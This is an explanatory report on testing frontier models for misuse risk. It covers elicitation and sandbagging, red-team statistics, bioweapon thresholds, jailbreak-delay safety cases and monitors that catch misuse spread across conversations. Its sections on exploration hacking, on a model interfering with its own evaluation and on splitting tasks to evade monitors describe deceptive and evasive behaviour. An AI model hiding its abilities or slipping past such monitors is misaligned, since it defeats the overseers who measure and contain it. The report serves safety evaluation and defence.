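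A real attacker might also have done better than OpenAI because, as Wallace and colleagues mention, OpenAI used little training data and simple software around the model. They tried having several copies of the model answer and taking the most common answer, which didn't help. They estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking challenge to solve 75% of them by repetition alone. A well-funded attacker might manage that against copies of software on their own machines, but needing so many attempts would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

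The finding applies to one model and the training methods of 2025. The paper warns that a series of open-weight releases could reach a dangerous level in small steps, much as the five successive models did in the bank example.

### Abilities that a model might hide

These tests assume that a model does its best when asked properly. But a model could perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, for instance because it detects that it is being tested and that a high score would lead to restrictions. By 2024, some researchers had proposed further training as a remedy. Barnett and Thiergart replied that this might work where people can supply examples of the skill, such as known software flaws, but not for skills that no human has.

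*Exploration Hacking* (2026) examines the problem in reinforcement learning, the method OpenAI used on gpt-oss. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Failure after such training is better evidence of safety than failure on a few prompts. But the method works only if the model sometimes succeeds. A model that could solve a task in 5% of attempts would produce about 50 successes to learn from in a thousand attempts. If it avoided every promising approach, so that only one attempt in 100,000 succeeded, there would be a 99% chance of no success in a thousand attempts. Training would then have nothing to strengthen, and testers would see the same flat score as from a model without the ability.

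The paper examines this risk in a simulation of OpenAI's biology test and on programming tasks from AI research. The risk is serious because training is the most demanding level of elicitation, so testers have few other options if a model can resist it.

Hidden abilities matter less for misuse than for the danger that an AI system acts on its own. As Barnett and Thiergart point out, misuse testers need to find only what people can draw out of a model. If a model's knowledge of fraud stays hidden from everyone, swindlers can't use it either. Hidden abilities become a misuse danger when a model does badly in tests but works normally for customers, or when somebody unlocks the ability after release.

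Testers also rely on AI for testing. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested the same model and to analyse the results. The company acknowledges that a model with dangerous aims could interfere with the measurement of its own abilities, but it found no sign of such aims in Claude Opus 4.6 and considers the risk small in this case.

### What sixty failures prove

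Suppose a red team tries 60 times to get a workable bank fraud from a model and fails every time. If each trial succeeds with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)⁶⁰

If a team sees no successes in about 60 trials, it can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is at most about 5%. If the rate were higher, the chance of seeing no successes would be below 5%. For any number of trials without a success, the approximate upper limit is 3 divided by that number.

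If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, the team would still see 60 failures in a row 55% of the time (0.99⁶⁰), but attackers who made 500 attempts between them would succeed at least once 99% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰).

Closing that gap takes a very large test. For attackers to have less than a 5% chance of even one success in 500 attempts, the success rate per attempt must be below about 0.01%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 29,000 trials without a success, nearly 60 times as many as the attackers will make. Automated tests can run that many trials, which is more than human testers can manage.

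The calculation also fails if the trials aren't independent. If the red team consists of six people who each have one idea and try it ten times, the 60 failures may count as only six trials. The upper limit then rises from 5% to 39%. Models make this worse by repeating themselves, as many did in the AI Security Institute's study. Dependence among attackers can help the bank, since 500 people who copy the same useless method from a forum have in effect made one attempt. But if one of them finds a method that works and posts it, the others will succeed far more often than the test suggested. The calculation also doesn't cover types of fraud that nobody thought to test.

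### Must testers be better than attackers?

More trials don't help if attackers are better than testers at getting what they want from the model. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a misuse test is reassuring only if the testers outperform the attackers at finding dangerous uses. They consider it extremely likely that current tests miss important threats or fail to bring out everything a model can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly concludes that established methods can't confidently estimate the worst a model could do.

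One reply is that testers have the advantage of being able to work with versions of a model that have no safeguards and to train it further, which an outsider with a chat window can't do. Anthropic tested several such versions of Claude Opus 4.6 from different stages of training and used the highest score from any version in its assessment. Barnett and Thiergart accept the point but add that testers lose this advantage if attackers get the model's parameters, whether through theft or an open-weight release. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss partly addresses this problem, because few attackers have training methods as good as OpenAI's. However, people who downloaded the model can keep improving their methods for years.

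Another reply is that testers don't have to be better than every attacker at drawing out a model's abilities. They can probably outdo an amateur, and highly skilled attackers may find it easier to do the work themselves than to get a model to do it. Barnett and Thiergart agree that this is plausible while models are no better than skilled people. It stops being true once a model offers something new or makes an attack much cheaper. GTG-1002, the group behind the automated espionage campaign, did take the trouble to build software around Claude Code.

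If testers fail to draw out a harmful ability, that is therefore reasonable evidence that a lone swindler would fail too, but poor evidence that a state would. Testers often don't know how skilled they would have to be to outdo a state, because governments keep the abilities of the most advanced attackers secret.

### Anthropic's higher weapons threshold

Companies that tie safeguards to thresholds have to decide whether a model has reached one despite this uncertainty. Anthropic uses "rule-out" tests, which are tasks that a model should be able to do if it has the dangerous ability, so failing them is evidence that it doesn't. Because the tasks are easier than the real thing, a pass is only weak evidence that the model has the ability, but it means the company can't use the tests to rule the ability out.

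Anthropic first had this difficulty with a lower threshold, which concerns help for people with basic scientific training. In a trial with Claude Opus 4, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. They scored 63% with an unguarded version of the model and 25% without it, which Anthropic reports as a 2.53-fold uplift, below the threshold of 2.8. But the 63% had a margin of 13 points either way, which alone allows for an uplift anywhere from 2 to 3. Anthropic switched on stronger protections as a precaution because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help such people.

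The higher threshold concerns help for more capable groups, including with new kinds of weapon. By February 2026, automated tests did little to rule out that a model had reached it. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.60 on a test of creative biology, compared with 0.14 for people with doctorates. The model also exceeded the upper limit on three of six computational biology tasks. Better evidence came from a trial in which experts used the model to work out a difficult laboratory procedure. Their answers averaged 5.6 critical failures, and Anthropic had decided beforehand that 1.8 or more would count in favour of ruling the threshold out.

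Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, but said this was "less clear" than it would like and that a clear answer might soon be "difficult or impossible". One reason was that it had only a limited understanding of the attackers and the abilities they would need, partly because it lacked access to restricted information. In its risk report from the same month, Anthropic rated the danger from new weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty.

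The risk report also mentions that the tests may underestimate how dangerous the model would be if a sophisticated attacker obtained its parameters. Anthropic had removed some of the model's training data to weaken its dangerous abilities, and such an attacker might be able to undo this with further training.

Anthropic later reworded the threshold, which it now calls CB-2. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the earlier version covered models that could assist expert-backed teams with moderate resources. The new version requires a model to be able to functionally substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification. In July 2026, it treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached the lower threshold but not CB-2.

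The change in wording affects the verdict. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. The same finding would have made a clear "no" much harder to defend under the old wording, which covered AI that could "significantly help" such attackers. But the new wording gives testers something more definite to look for. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls substitution for scarce experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that path.

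*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a more recent model, points out that Anthropic's conclusions still depend on evaluations that take a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026. Trials with experts tend to be small, so a trial with no successes is still consistent with a wide range of success rates.

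A company can also rely less on a yes-or-no judgment about whether a model has reached a threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Anthropic introduced protective measures for both thresholds with Mythos 5 and Fable 5, although it judged that the models had reached only the lower one. The essay proposes warning levels between the two, based on which obstacles to making a weapon a model helps remove. Testers could then report that a model had removed one obstacle, which a test can show, without first settling whether it could replace a world-leading specialist.

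## Measuring how much safeguards slow an attacker

A company that can't rule out a dangerous ability in its model may still release the model if its safeguards keep attackers from using that ability. The company can check this by having a red team try to get past the safeguards. A jailbreak is a way past the safeguards, and a universal jailbreak is one that works for a wide range of harmful requests.

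A pass-or-fail test is almost useless for comparing safeguards, because by December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. However, the time needed to break the safeguards varied greatly. AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse on two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first model's safeguards and more than 7 hours to get past the second's. The second model's safeguards would probably deter someone with only an hour to spare.

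Passing a red-team test wouldn't mean much, since the safeguards could be strong or the red team could have stopped too soon. Makers of safes address this problem by rating how many minutes each safe resists a skilled person with tools. A bank can then choose a safe based on how long a burglar is likely to have.

### Five steps for testing safeguards

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) gives developers a procedure for this kind of test. The developer first states what the safeguards must achieve, preferably naming the attackers and the assumptions. For example, a red team can try to break the requirement that "a lone swindler without technical skill must not be able to get usable letters in the bank's name." Nobody can test a safeguard against "users may not commit fraud," because that is a rule for users.

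The developer then lists its safeguards, which AISI divides into three kinds. System safeguards stop people with access from getting harmful help, access safeguards keep attackers off the system, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working as attackers learn.

The third step is to gather evidence that the safeguards are strong enough, which can come from red teams, fixed sets of test requests or automated attacks. Outsiders should either collect some of this evidence or check it. The fourth step is to plan regular reassessments, since people keep finding new jailbreaks. Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify claiming that the safeguards meet the requirement. AISI also sees value in showing this reasoning to outside reviewers and publishing a version of it.

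These steps suit almost any threat, but they don't determine how much delay is enough. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addresses that question and introduces a worked example, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from AISI and several other organisations. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level.

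### From a red team's hours to a delay

In the example, an imaginary developer has a model that, without safeguards, would give real help with some large-scale harm. The developer can't argue that the model lacks the ability, so it has to show that the safeguards keep the added risk below a threshold. The harm could be deaths or financial losses, such as those from a large fraud against a bank's customers.

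Clymer and colleagues assume the attacker is a novice, meaning one person with less than $30,000 and little or no relevant experience. The attacker faces a model trained to refuse, filters on requests and answers, identity checks, account bans and daily patches. The developer also pays a bounty to people who report jailbreaks.

Experts first write a set of requests such a novice would need answered. The set covers every stage of the crime, in roughly the same proportions as a real attacker's requests. For the bank, it would include requests about finding victims, talking to them and moving the money. The people who build the safeguards don't see the set, because they might otherwise strengthen the model against those requests alone. If the real requests are too dangerous to show to testers, the experts write milder substitutes, and the developer must show that its safeguards treat both alike.

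The red team consists of members of the public who compete for the bounty and contractors with a record of getting past safeguards. Contractors earn a bonus for success, own no shares in the company, and lose their place if they do much worse than their colleagues. Testers may word a request however they like, take the requests in any order, and use anything a novice could find or buy.

Graders score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unguarded model's answer. A real novice would lose time by acting on a wrong answer, so the most realistic test would penalise testers for submitting one. Clymer and colleagues leave out this penalty and instead limit testers to one submission every five minutes. This makes the testers' job easier than the novice's, so the test errs towards underestimating how much the safeguards slow an attacker.

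Each tester's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent getting past safeguards. The shape of the curve matters as well as the total. Suppose a tester fulfils 2 of 50 requests in her first 10 hours, then finds a universal jailbreak and fulfils the other 48 in the next 2 hours. Her average is about four requests an hour, but a novice who gave up after a day's work would have fulfilled almost none. The developer combines the testers' curves and extends the trend beyond the period of the test.

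Account bans need a separate test, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them, but lets them continue and adds time to their score. To determine how much time to add, a second red team tries to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result to account for illegal methods the team can't use. If a tester works for 12 hours and would have lost three accounts, each taking 10 hours to replace, her curve shows 42 hours.

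Patches can distort the results in the other direction. The imaginary developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours, and its experts judge that a novice can't use more than three answers a day. A jailbreak that lasts one day therefore gives a novice at most three useful answers, but a tester could get through all 50 requests before the patch arrives. To correct for this, the developer patches during the test after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. If testers find too few jailbreaks to judge the patches, the developer can make several variants of one jailbreak, give them to different testers and treat each as a separate trial.

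### From delay to risk

Whether 42 hours is a serious obstacle depends on how long attackers are willing to keep going. Clymer and colleagues describe this relationship with two functions:

* **p(t)** is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time t on it. It has one version for a world without the model, one for the unguarded model and one for the model with safeguards.
* **f(t)** is the distribution of the time that attackers will spend, such as the share who give up after one month or after nine.

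If there are *a* attempts a year, then

expected successes = a × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success, weighted by how many attackers last for each length of time. Multiplying the result by the average harm from one success gives the yearly risk. The model's uplift is the risk with the safeguarded model minus the risk without any model. (The paper's printed formula for the world without the model contains the unguarded model's curve, which must be a slip, since the definitions provide a separate curve for that case.)

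Experts estimate the number of attempts, the distribution of time and the chance of success without the model. Tests of the model's abilities help them estimate the curve for the unguarded model. The red team's results then convert that curve into the one for the safeguarded model. If an attacker makes Q requests a day to the unguarded model, r requests take r/Q days. Getting the same requests past the safeguards takes an extra time E(r), so

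p with safeguards (r/Q + E(r)) = p without safeguards (r/Q)

In this model, safeguards only delay an attacker, without limiting what he can eventually achieve. They reduce risk because some attackers give up before they succeed.

The figures in this example are invented. Each year, 100 novices attempt a large fraud against a bank's customers. Of these, 80 give up after one month, 15 after three months and 5 after nine. The red team finds that for each day of useful help, an attacker spends two extra days getting past safeguards, so the work takes three times as long. A novice who lasts three months gets only as far as they would in one month using the model without safeguards.

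| | Gives up after one month | Gives up after three months | Gives up after nine months | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 80 | 15 | 5 | |
| Chance of success without the model | 0% | 1% | 5% | 0.4 |
| Chance with the unguarded model | 4% | 20% | 40% | 8.2 |
| Chance with safeguards | 0% | 4% | 20% | 1.6 |

The last row, for example, comes from 80 × 0 + 15 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.20 = 1.6. The one-month group has no chance because its members get only ten days' worth of help, and Clymer and colleagues assume that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks.

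The model would add 7.8 successful frauds a year without safeguards (8.2 minus 0.4) and 1.2 with them (1.6 minus 0.4). A developer whose threshold is two extra frauds a year can release the model only with safeguards. The same delay stops the one-month group but only halves the success rate of the nine-month group, whose five members account for 1.0 of the 1.6 remaining frauds.

### Attackers who don't fit the case

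Suppose that the experts were wrong about persistence, and the 100 attackers divide into 40 who last one month, 30 who last three and 30 who last nine. The model, the safeguards and the red team's curves are unchanged. With safeguards, expected successes rise to 7.2, compared with 1.8 without the model. The model now adds 5.4 frauds a year, nearly three times the threshold. More red teaming would not have revealed the mistake, because it is in the estimate of how long attackers persist.

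Attackers with enough money can avoid the delay by buying a jailbreak. The imaginary developer buys jailbreaks on the black market only if their price falls to what a novice might pay, so one that costs $50,000 could stay on sale. The gang of five from the earlier example could afford it. Suppose five such gangs join the original 100 novices, and each gang works for nine months with jailbreaks that make the safeguards irrelevant. If their chances match those in the table, they add 5 × (40% − 5%) = 1.75 frauds. The total increase is then 2.95 a year, which is also above the threshold.

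Real gangs are more skilled than novices, so their uplift could be smaller than this. They would also have to buy a new jailbreak whenever a patch closed the old one. The payments clerk has far less than $30,000, but he knows the bank, so he isn't a novice either.

The most detailed part of Clymer and colleagues' argument, with its curves and formulas, concerns novices. They cover other attackers by claiming that the model can't add serious risk through them, and the only evidence they list for this claim is an expert assessment of the tests of the model's abilities.

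### Assumptions that an unforeseen threat would break

The same claim also covers only the route to harm that the developer tested. If the red team measured delays for fraud by people posing as bank staff, the result doesn't apply to false loan applications. An unlisted route adds nothing to the estimated risk, as in the sum over NIST's threat profiles.

The test requests must also represent what attackers will ask. AISI's results suggest that a delay measured on one set of requests may not hold for another, even on the same system. Its testers often found jailbreaks much more easily for requests outside biological misuse, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. One reason is that companies build some filters for a single subject.

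When there are many routes to a harm, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or close to harmless uses. If testers can't get help from the AI with those, attackers probably can't get help with harder ones. This is a sensible way to cover routes that are too numerous to test individually, but it is less useful for a route nobody has thought of, because nobody can check whether that route is harder than the tested tasks.

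The case also requires red-team members who are, on average, more capable than an individual novice and at least as well equipped. A developer can probably arrange this before release. Afterwards, many more people will look for jailbreaks, some of them for fun, and a novice only has to copy what they publish. Clymer and colleagues therefore keep the red team working after release and let it search the same forums and black markets. The comparison still fails if the attacker is a professional who finds his own jailbreaks and keeps them secret.

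The formulas also make simplifications that may not hold. They fix the number of attempts, although a capable model might lead people to try who otherwise never would. If it doubled the attempts in the original example to 200, the expected successes with safeguards would double to 3.2 a year, and the increase over a world without the model would be 2.8 a year instead of 1.2. The formulas also assume that AI affects risk only by changing how long things take, and that attackers ask for the same help in the same order as they would from an unguarded model, though a swindler blocked on one route might well try another.

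Clymer and colleagues accept that some of these assumptions are false but argue that developers can make all of them cautious. They describe their analysis as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Raising a number, such as the number of attempts, is a simple way to be cautious, but deciding on a cautious allowance for an unknown route is much harder. A developer that is too cautious and keeps predicting dangers that don't exist will also restrict a useful model needlessly.

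### A deadline for reacting

The estimate made before release won't stay correct, so Clymer and colleagues add three rules. The developer releases the model only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. It keeps testing the safeguards while the model is in use. If the forecast shows risk rising above the threshold, the developer must correct the problem within one month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access to the model.

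The one-month deadline is a placeholder, and a real developer would have to show that its own deadline is short enough. It can do this by simulating a sudden failure of its safeguards. In the simulation, attackers start at random times, and on a chosen day a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards worthless. Attackers who have already started keep their progress and advance faster from then on. In the paper's example, the yearly rate of harm takes three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that reacts within one month has time to spare. At the bank, such a jailbreak would eventually raise extra frauds from 1.2 to 7.8 a year, but a novice who started on the day it appeared would still need at least two weeks to finish.

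This approach only works for slow crimes. A swindler who needs a few letters can get them within minutes of finding a jailbreak, and customers may pay the same day. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem. The one-month deadline also starts only when the developer's estimate rises, which won't happen if a gang keeps its jailbreak to itself or uses the model for a kind of fraud that isn't in the test.

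### Published measurements

AISI's two tests of biological safeguards remain the clearest published comparison. Testers spent 10 minutes finding and applying a publicly known weakness in one test, and 7 hours developing a new attack in the other. AISI expects a novice would take far longer. It also cautions that a model's compliance may be a poor guide to risk, because the answers could be wrong or too hard for a novice to use.

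For hacking, the most detailed figures concern Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with extra safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a set of realistic attack tasks that older models could usually complete, so if a tester can't get Fable 5 to complete one, the reason is probably the safeguards rather than a lack of ability. At launch, Anthropic also reported on a bounty for outside testers.

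| Tester and target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, biological safeguards of the earlier model | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak |
| AISI, biological safeguards of the later model | Over 7 hours | Universal jailbreak |
| AISI, hacking safeguards of Fable 5 | A few hours | Jailbreak for single questions about hacking |
| AISI, hacking safeguards of Fable 5 | About two more days | Help with several steps of an attack, but only sometimes, and no reliable way to complete long tasks |
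| Outside testers in Anthropic's bounty, Fable 5 | Over 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |

The hours in the table are not a sound basis for ranking these systems. AISI had little time with Fable 5 and had to adapt its methods to long tasks. It says that its interim results neither measure the relative strength of the safeguards nor allow comparison with its other tests. The bounty's 1,000 hours are a total, which could mean ten people working 100 hours each or a thousand people working one hour each, and only the first would reveal much about a persistent attacker. Within days, AISI's experts made progress towards the kind of jailbreak that bounty participants had not produced.

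Anthropic expects the hacking safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. It thinks it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak, so it aims to make the remaining ones take enough time and effort that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. To estimate the risk from a safeguard that lasts several days, a developer would also have to estimate how many attackers would persist that long.

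A jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours to find may delay an attacker very little. Suppose a fraud requires 30 eight-hour days of help from a model. If one jailbreak works throughout, finding it adds less than a day. If the developer patches it every night and the attacker needs seven hours to find each replacement, he spends 210 hours on jailbreaks, or about 26 extra working days. Most of that delay depends on the developer noticing and patching the jailbreaks.

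Success rates are easier to collect than the hours an attack takes, but harder to interpret. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent and every request that the model didn't refuse produced something useful, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average with Astra and between 2 and 3 with the older model. That is an improvement, but 12 attempts would hardly delay an attacker who automated them. The calculation leaves out OpenAI's other safeguards, such as separate filters and the detection of suspicious accounts, which might stop the attacker sooner.

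A rate can also describe how much a jailbreak unlocks. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI's experts found a jailbreak that worked for all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. An attacker who has such a jailbreak can make further requests with almost no extra effort, so the most important figure is how many hours it takes to find one.

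Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, states that the company has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. How reassuring that is depends on how hard the testers looked, as with the red team's 60 failures.

More capable models don't necessarily have better safeguards. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition, and the test scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI attributes most of the differences to how much work companies put into their defences. It found that attacks on open-weight models take about as little time as attacks on the less well-defended closed models. In the formula, E(r) is close to zero for anyone who uses a copy without refusals or filters, and the developer can't patch that copy.

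Expert hours may also become a less useful measure of delay. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can replace an expert's time with computing power, developers will have to measure the delay in money as well as hours. A $30,000 limit may then exclude fewer attackers than it did when they had to hire an expert.

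## Detecting misuse that matches no known pattern

Developers use monitors, systems that read a model's interactions and flag suspected cases, to detect jailbreaks and other misuse. Most monitors look for harms that someone has already described. For example, a monitor for bank fraud compares each conversation with a description of what that fraud looks like. To find a fraud that nobody has described, a developer needs software that groups similar conversations and flags unusual ones, so that a person can judge whether anything is wrong.

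### Nine swindlers and a thousand false alarms

Suppose a chatbot has a million users and 10 of them are scammers. A monitor catches 90% of the scammers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 9 scammers and about 1,000 innocent users, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged users are scammers.

Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, use Bayes' rule for this calculation:

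share of flags that are right = (c × m) / (c × m + f × (1 − m))

Here c is the share of misuse the monitor catches, m is the share of accounts that misuse the model, and f is the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases the monitor flags. When m is tiny, f matters far more than c. Raising c from 90% to 100% catches one more swindler, while cutting f from 0.1% to 0.001% removes about 990 false alarms.

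Reviewing a thousand false alarms at 15 minutes each would take about 250 hours, which a large company can manage. The problem becomes much worse if the monitor checks each conversation instead of each account. If each person has 100 conversations and the monitor has an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, nearly 10% of innocent users, or about 95,000 people, will trigger at least one alarm.

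A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If it keeps 90% of the flagged swindlers and clears 99% of the innocent people, about 8 swindlers and 10 innocent people remain. But this works only if the two checks make different mistakes. Both would probably flag a teacher who writes sample scam letters for a fraud-awareness course.

Published tests often don't show how many flags would be wrong if misuse were rare, because half of their cases are harmful. Srivastav and colleagues studied monitors for covert manipulation of users by models, but the same arithmetic applies to misuse by people. For one kind of manipulation, 82% of GPT-4.1's flags were right when half the answers were manipulative. With the same error rates, only about 19% would be right if 5% of the answers were manipulative.

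### When in a conversation the alarm sounds

The simplest monitor for named harms reads one conversation at a time. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) report that such a monitor caught nearly every hacking attempt within a single conversation, at a false positive rate of 5% per session. That is a strong test result, but at that rate the monitor would raise 50,000 false alarms for every million harmless sessions.

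An alarm also has to come in time, because stolen data can't be taken back and stolen payments often can't be recovered. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitor configurations at Oxford on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. In some transcripts, the user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. In others, an attacker has planted instructions in something an honest user's agent reads, such as an email. The rest are harmless or end with the agent refusing.

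For each harmful transcript, the team defined a harm window that starts when the agent first commits to doing anything harmful and ends with the action that carries out the attacker's overall goal. In one 72-message transcript, the agent agrees at message 25 to send a deceptive email to a company's staff, and at message 68 it sends the stolen data to the attacker. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls between those two messages. A flag at message 1 would interrupt the agent without good evidence, and a flag at message 71 would come too late.

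The table gives results for four monitors that used the same language model, Gemma 4. AUC is the chance that a monitor gives a random harmful transcript a higher suspicion score than a random harmless one, so random scoring would get 0.5. Each of the two percentages is taken at the alarm setting that gives the best result while raising false alarms on no more than 10% of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor does | AUC, split-up requests | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag inside the harm window | AUC, planted instructions |
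|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the agent's latest message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 |
| Reads everything so far and judges the intent of the requests | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 |
| Reads everything so far and judges the agent's latest action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 |
| Picks out suspicious quotations, then judges those | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 |

The two percentages are for split-up requests. The monitor that judges intent has the highest AUC of the four on these requests, but its first flag falls inside the window only 17% of the time. It also fails on planted instructions, where the user's own requests are honest. Judging the agent's actions works for both kinds of attack, whoever is behind them.

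Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. This is a smaller fault than it looks, because an early flag could give a company good reason to watch the rest of the conversation more closely, even though it is a poor reason to ban someone. Many of the early flags fell on preparatory steps, and only 1 of the 21 that the team examined came before any harmful content had appeared. Allowing flags up to four messages before the window raised the timing scores by 14 to 27 percentage points.

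Monitors also flagged requests that the agent refused. Pramod and colleagues edited copies of harmful transcripts so that the agent refuses at the point where it would first have done harm. Monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48% of these copies on most of the models tested. The team counts these flags as false alarms, but a fraud investigator might disagree, since a swindler who is refused may well try again.

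The benchmark probably makes detection look easier than it is. A single model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated their tools, and other models labelled where the harm begins. The team acknowledges that a good score is no evidence that a monitor would catch someone trying to evade it. A 10% false positive rate would also be far too high for an alarm that sends every case it flags to a human reviewer.

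### Pieces of a fraud in separate conversations

An attacker can avoid a monitor that reads one conversation at a time by spreading the work over several. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) measured how much this helps by giving nine models the parts of two harmful tasks. They counted an attempt as a success if it produced at least half of what the task required. On average, attempts succeeded 18.7% of the time when all the parts were in one message, 26% when they came one after another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each came in a new conversation. Some models gave no more help when the parts were separate.

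Their detector, published in August 2026 and also called Magnet, records what each user has obtained. Experts first divide each known attack into components. Suppose a fraud needs a fake web page, a message, a list of victims and an account to receive the money. A scammer gets the web page from the AI on Monday and the list on Thursday. A language model reads only the AI's answers in each conversation and marks which components they contain, giving (1, 0, 0, 0) for Monday and (0, 0, 1, 0) for Thursday. Magnet combines these into (1, 0, 1, 0), or two of the four components. If the alarm is set at half, Magnet flags the user.

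The detector ignores users' stated reasons, so claiming to be a student doesn't help a user evade it. Repeating requests or adding harmless ones doesn't remove components from the record either.

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. F1 is a single score that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that were right.

| Detector | What it examines | Attacks caught | Flags that were right | F1 |
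|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per session | Each conversation separately | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0% |
| Compression | The 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's conversations | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | The components a user has obtained so far | 75.0% | About 95% | 84.0% |

Most of the gain comes from looking at more than one conversation. The percentages are consistent with a test of 168 attacks and 168 harmless cases, in which Magnet caught 126 attacks and the compression detector caught 121. A difference of five attacks is too small to show that Magnet is generally better. The difference was clearer when an attacker flooded the history with copies of one session. With 25 copies, the compression detector caught 43% of attacks, down from 59%, because the copies crowded out other evidence. Magnet caught 66%, down from 73%.

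On the same reading of the percentages, Magnet wrongly flagged 6 of the 168 harmless cases, or 3.6%. Among the million chatbot users, that rate would produce about 36,000 false alarms for 7 or 8 swindlers. The rate for ordinary users might be lower, since some of the test's harmless cases were failed attacks. But because Magnet keeps each component on record, it may also flag innocent people, such as a freelance web developer who builds a login page in March and writes a customer email in October.

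Magnet can count only the components of frauds that experts have already broken down for its library, so it will miss a fraud that exploits some new payment service. Isak and Dressman leave the discovery of new attacks to future work. They also assume that the attacker uses one account and doesn't adapt to the detector.

Real attackers do spread their work. GTG-1002, the group behind the automated espionage campaign, divided its operation into small tasks that looked innocent, and Anthropic identified it by combining evidence from separate sessions. Brown and colleagues built a monitor that does this across accounts while the attack is still going on:

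1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score.
2. The system turns the request and its context into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. It adds the request to the nearest existing cluster, whichever account it came from, or starts a new cluster.
4. When a request looks suspicious, or a cluster has collected enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the related ones together and decides whether they form an attack.

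The monitor noticeably delayed answers to only about 1% of requests. In simulated traffic, it caught attacks split across accounts about 30% earlier than a standard monitor. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same jailbreak on several accounts.

The advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, and the tests had only 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, whereas the example of the million accounts has nearly 100,000 harmless accounts per swindler. The "attacks" in the tests were hacking puzzles, which the monitor was instructed to treat as forbidden. The clustering works without a description of the attack, but the last step still requires one, so an unfamiliar kind of fraud could form a clear cluster and still not be flagged.

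### Clio and the search without a list

Telling a monitor to flag anything suspicious is a poor substitute for telling it which harm to look for. Srivastav and colleagues compared the two approaches on covert manipulation. OpenAI's o3 missed 22% of cases when told which kind of manipulation to look for, and 52% when not told. Without that information, Claude Opus 4's false positive rate rose from 15% to 66%, and the newer GPT-5.4 still missed 27% of cases.

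Another approach uses software only to organise conversations and leaves people to judge what is harmful. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes such a system, which Anthropic built for conversations with its Claude models. A model summarises each conversation, for example by the task the user wanted done. The system converts the summaries into embeddings, groups similar ones, and has a model give each group a title and description. It then arranges thousands of groups into a hierarchy and a map. An analyst can start from a broad heading such as writing and move down to a group that looks odd. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

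In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category. Among real conversations, it found a large group in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of these conversations broke Anthropic's rules by itself, but investigators found that the accounts were automated and coordinated to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them. In another group, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. Clio also led Anthropic to accounts that were reselling access to Claude.

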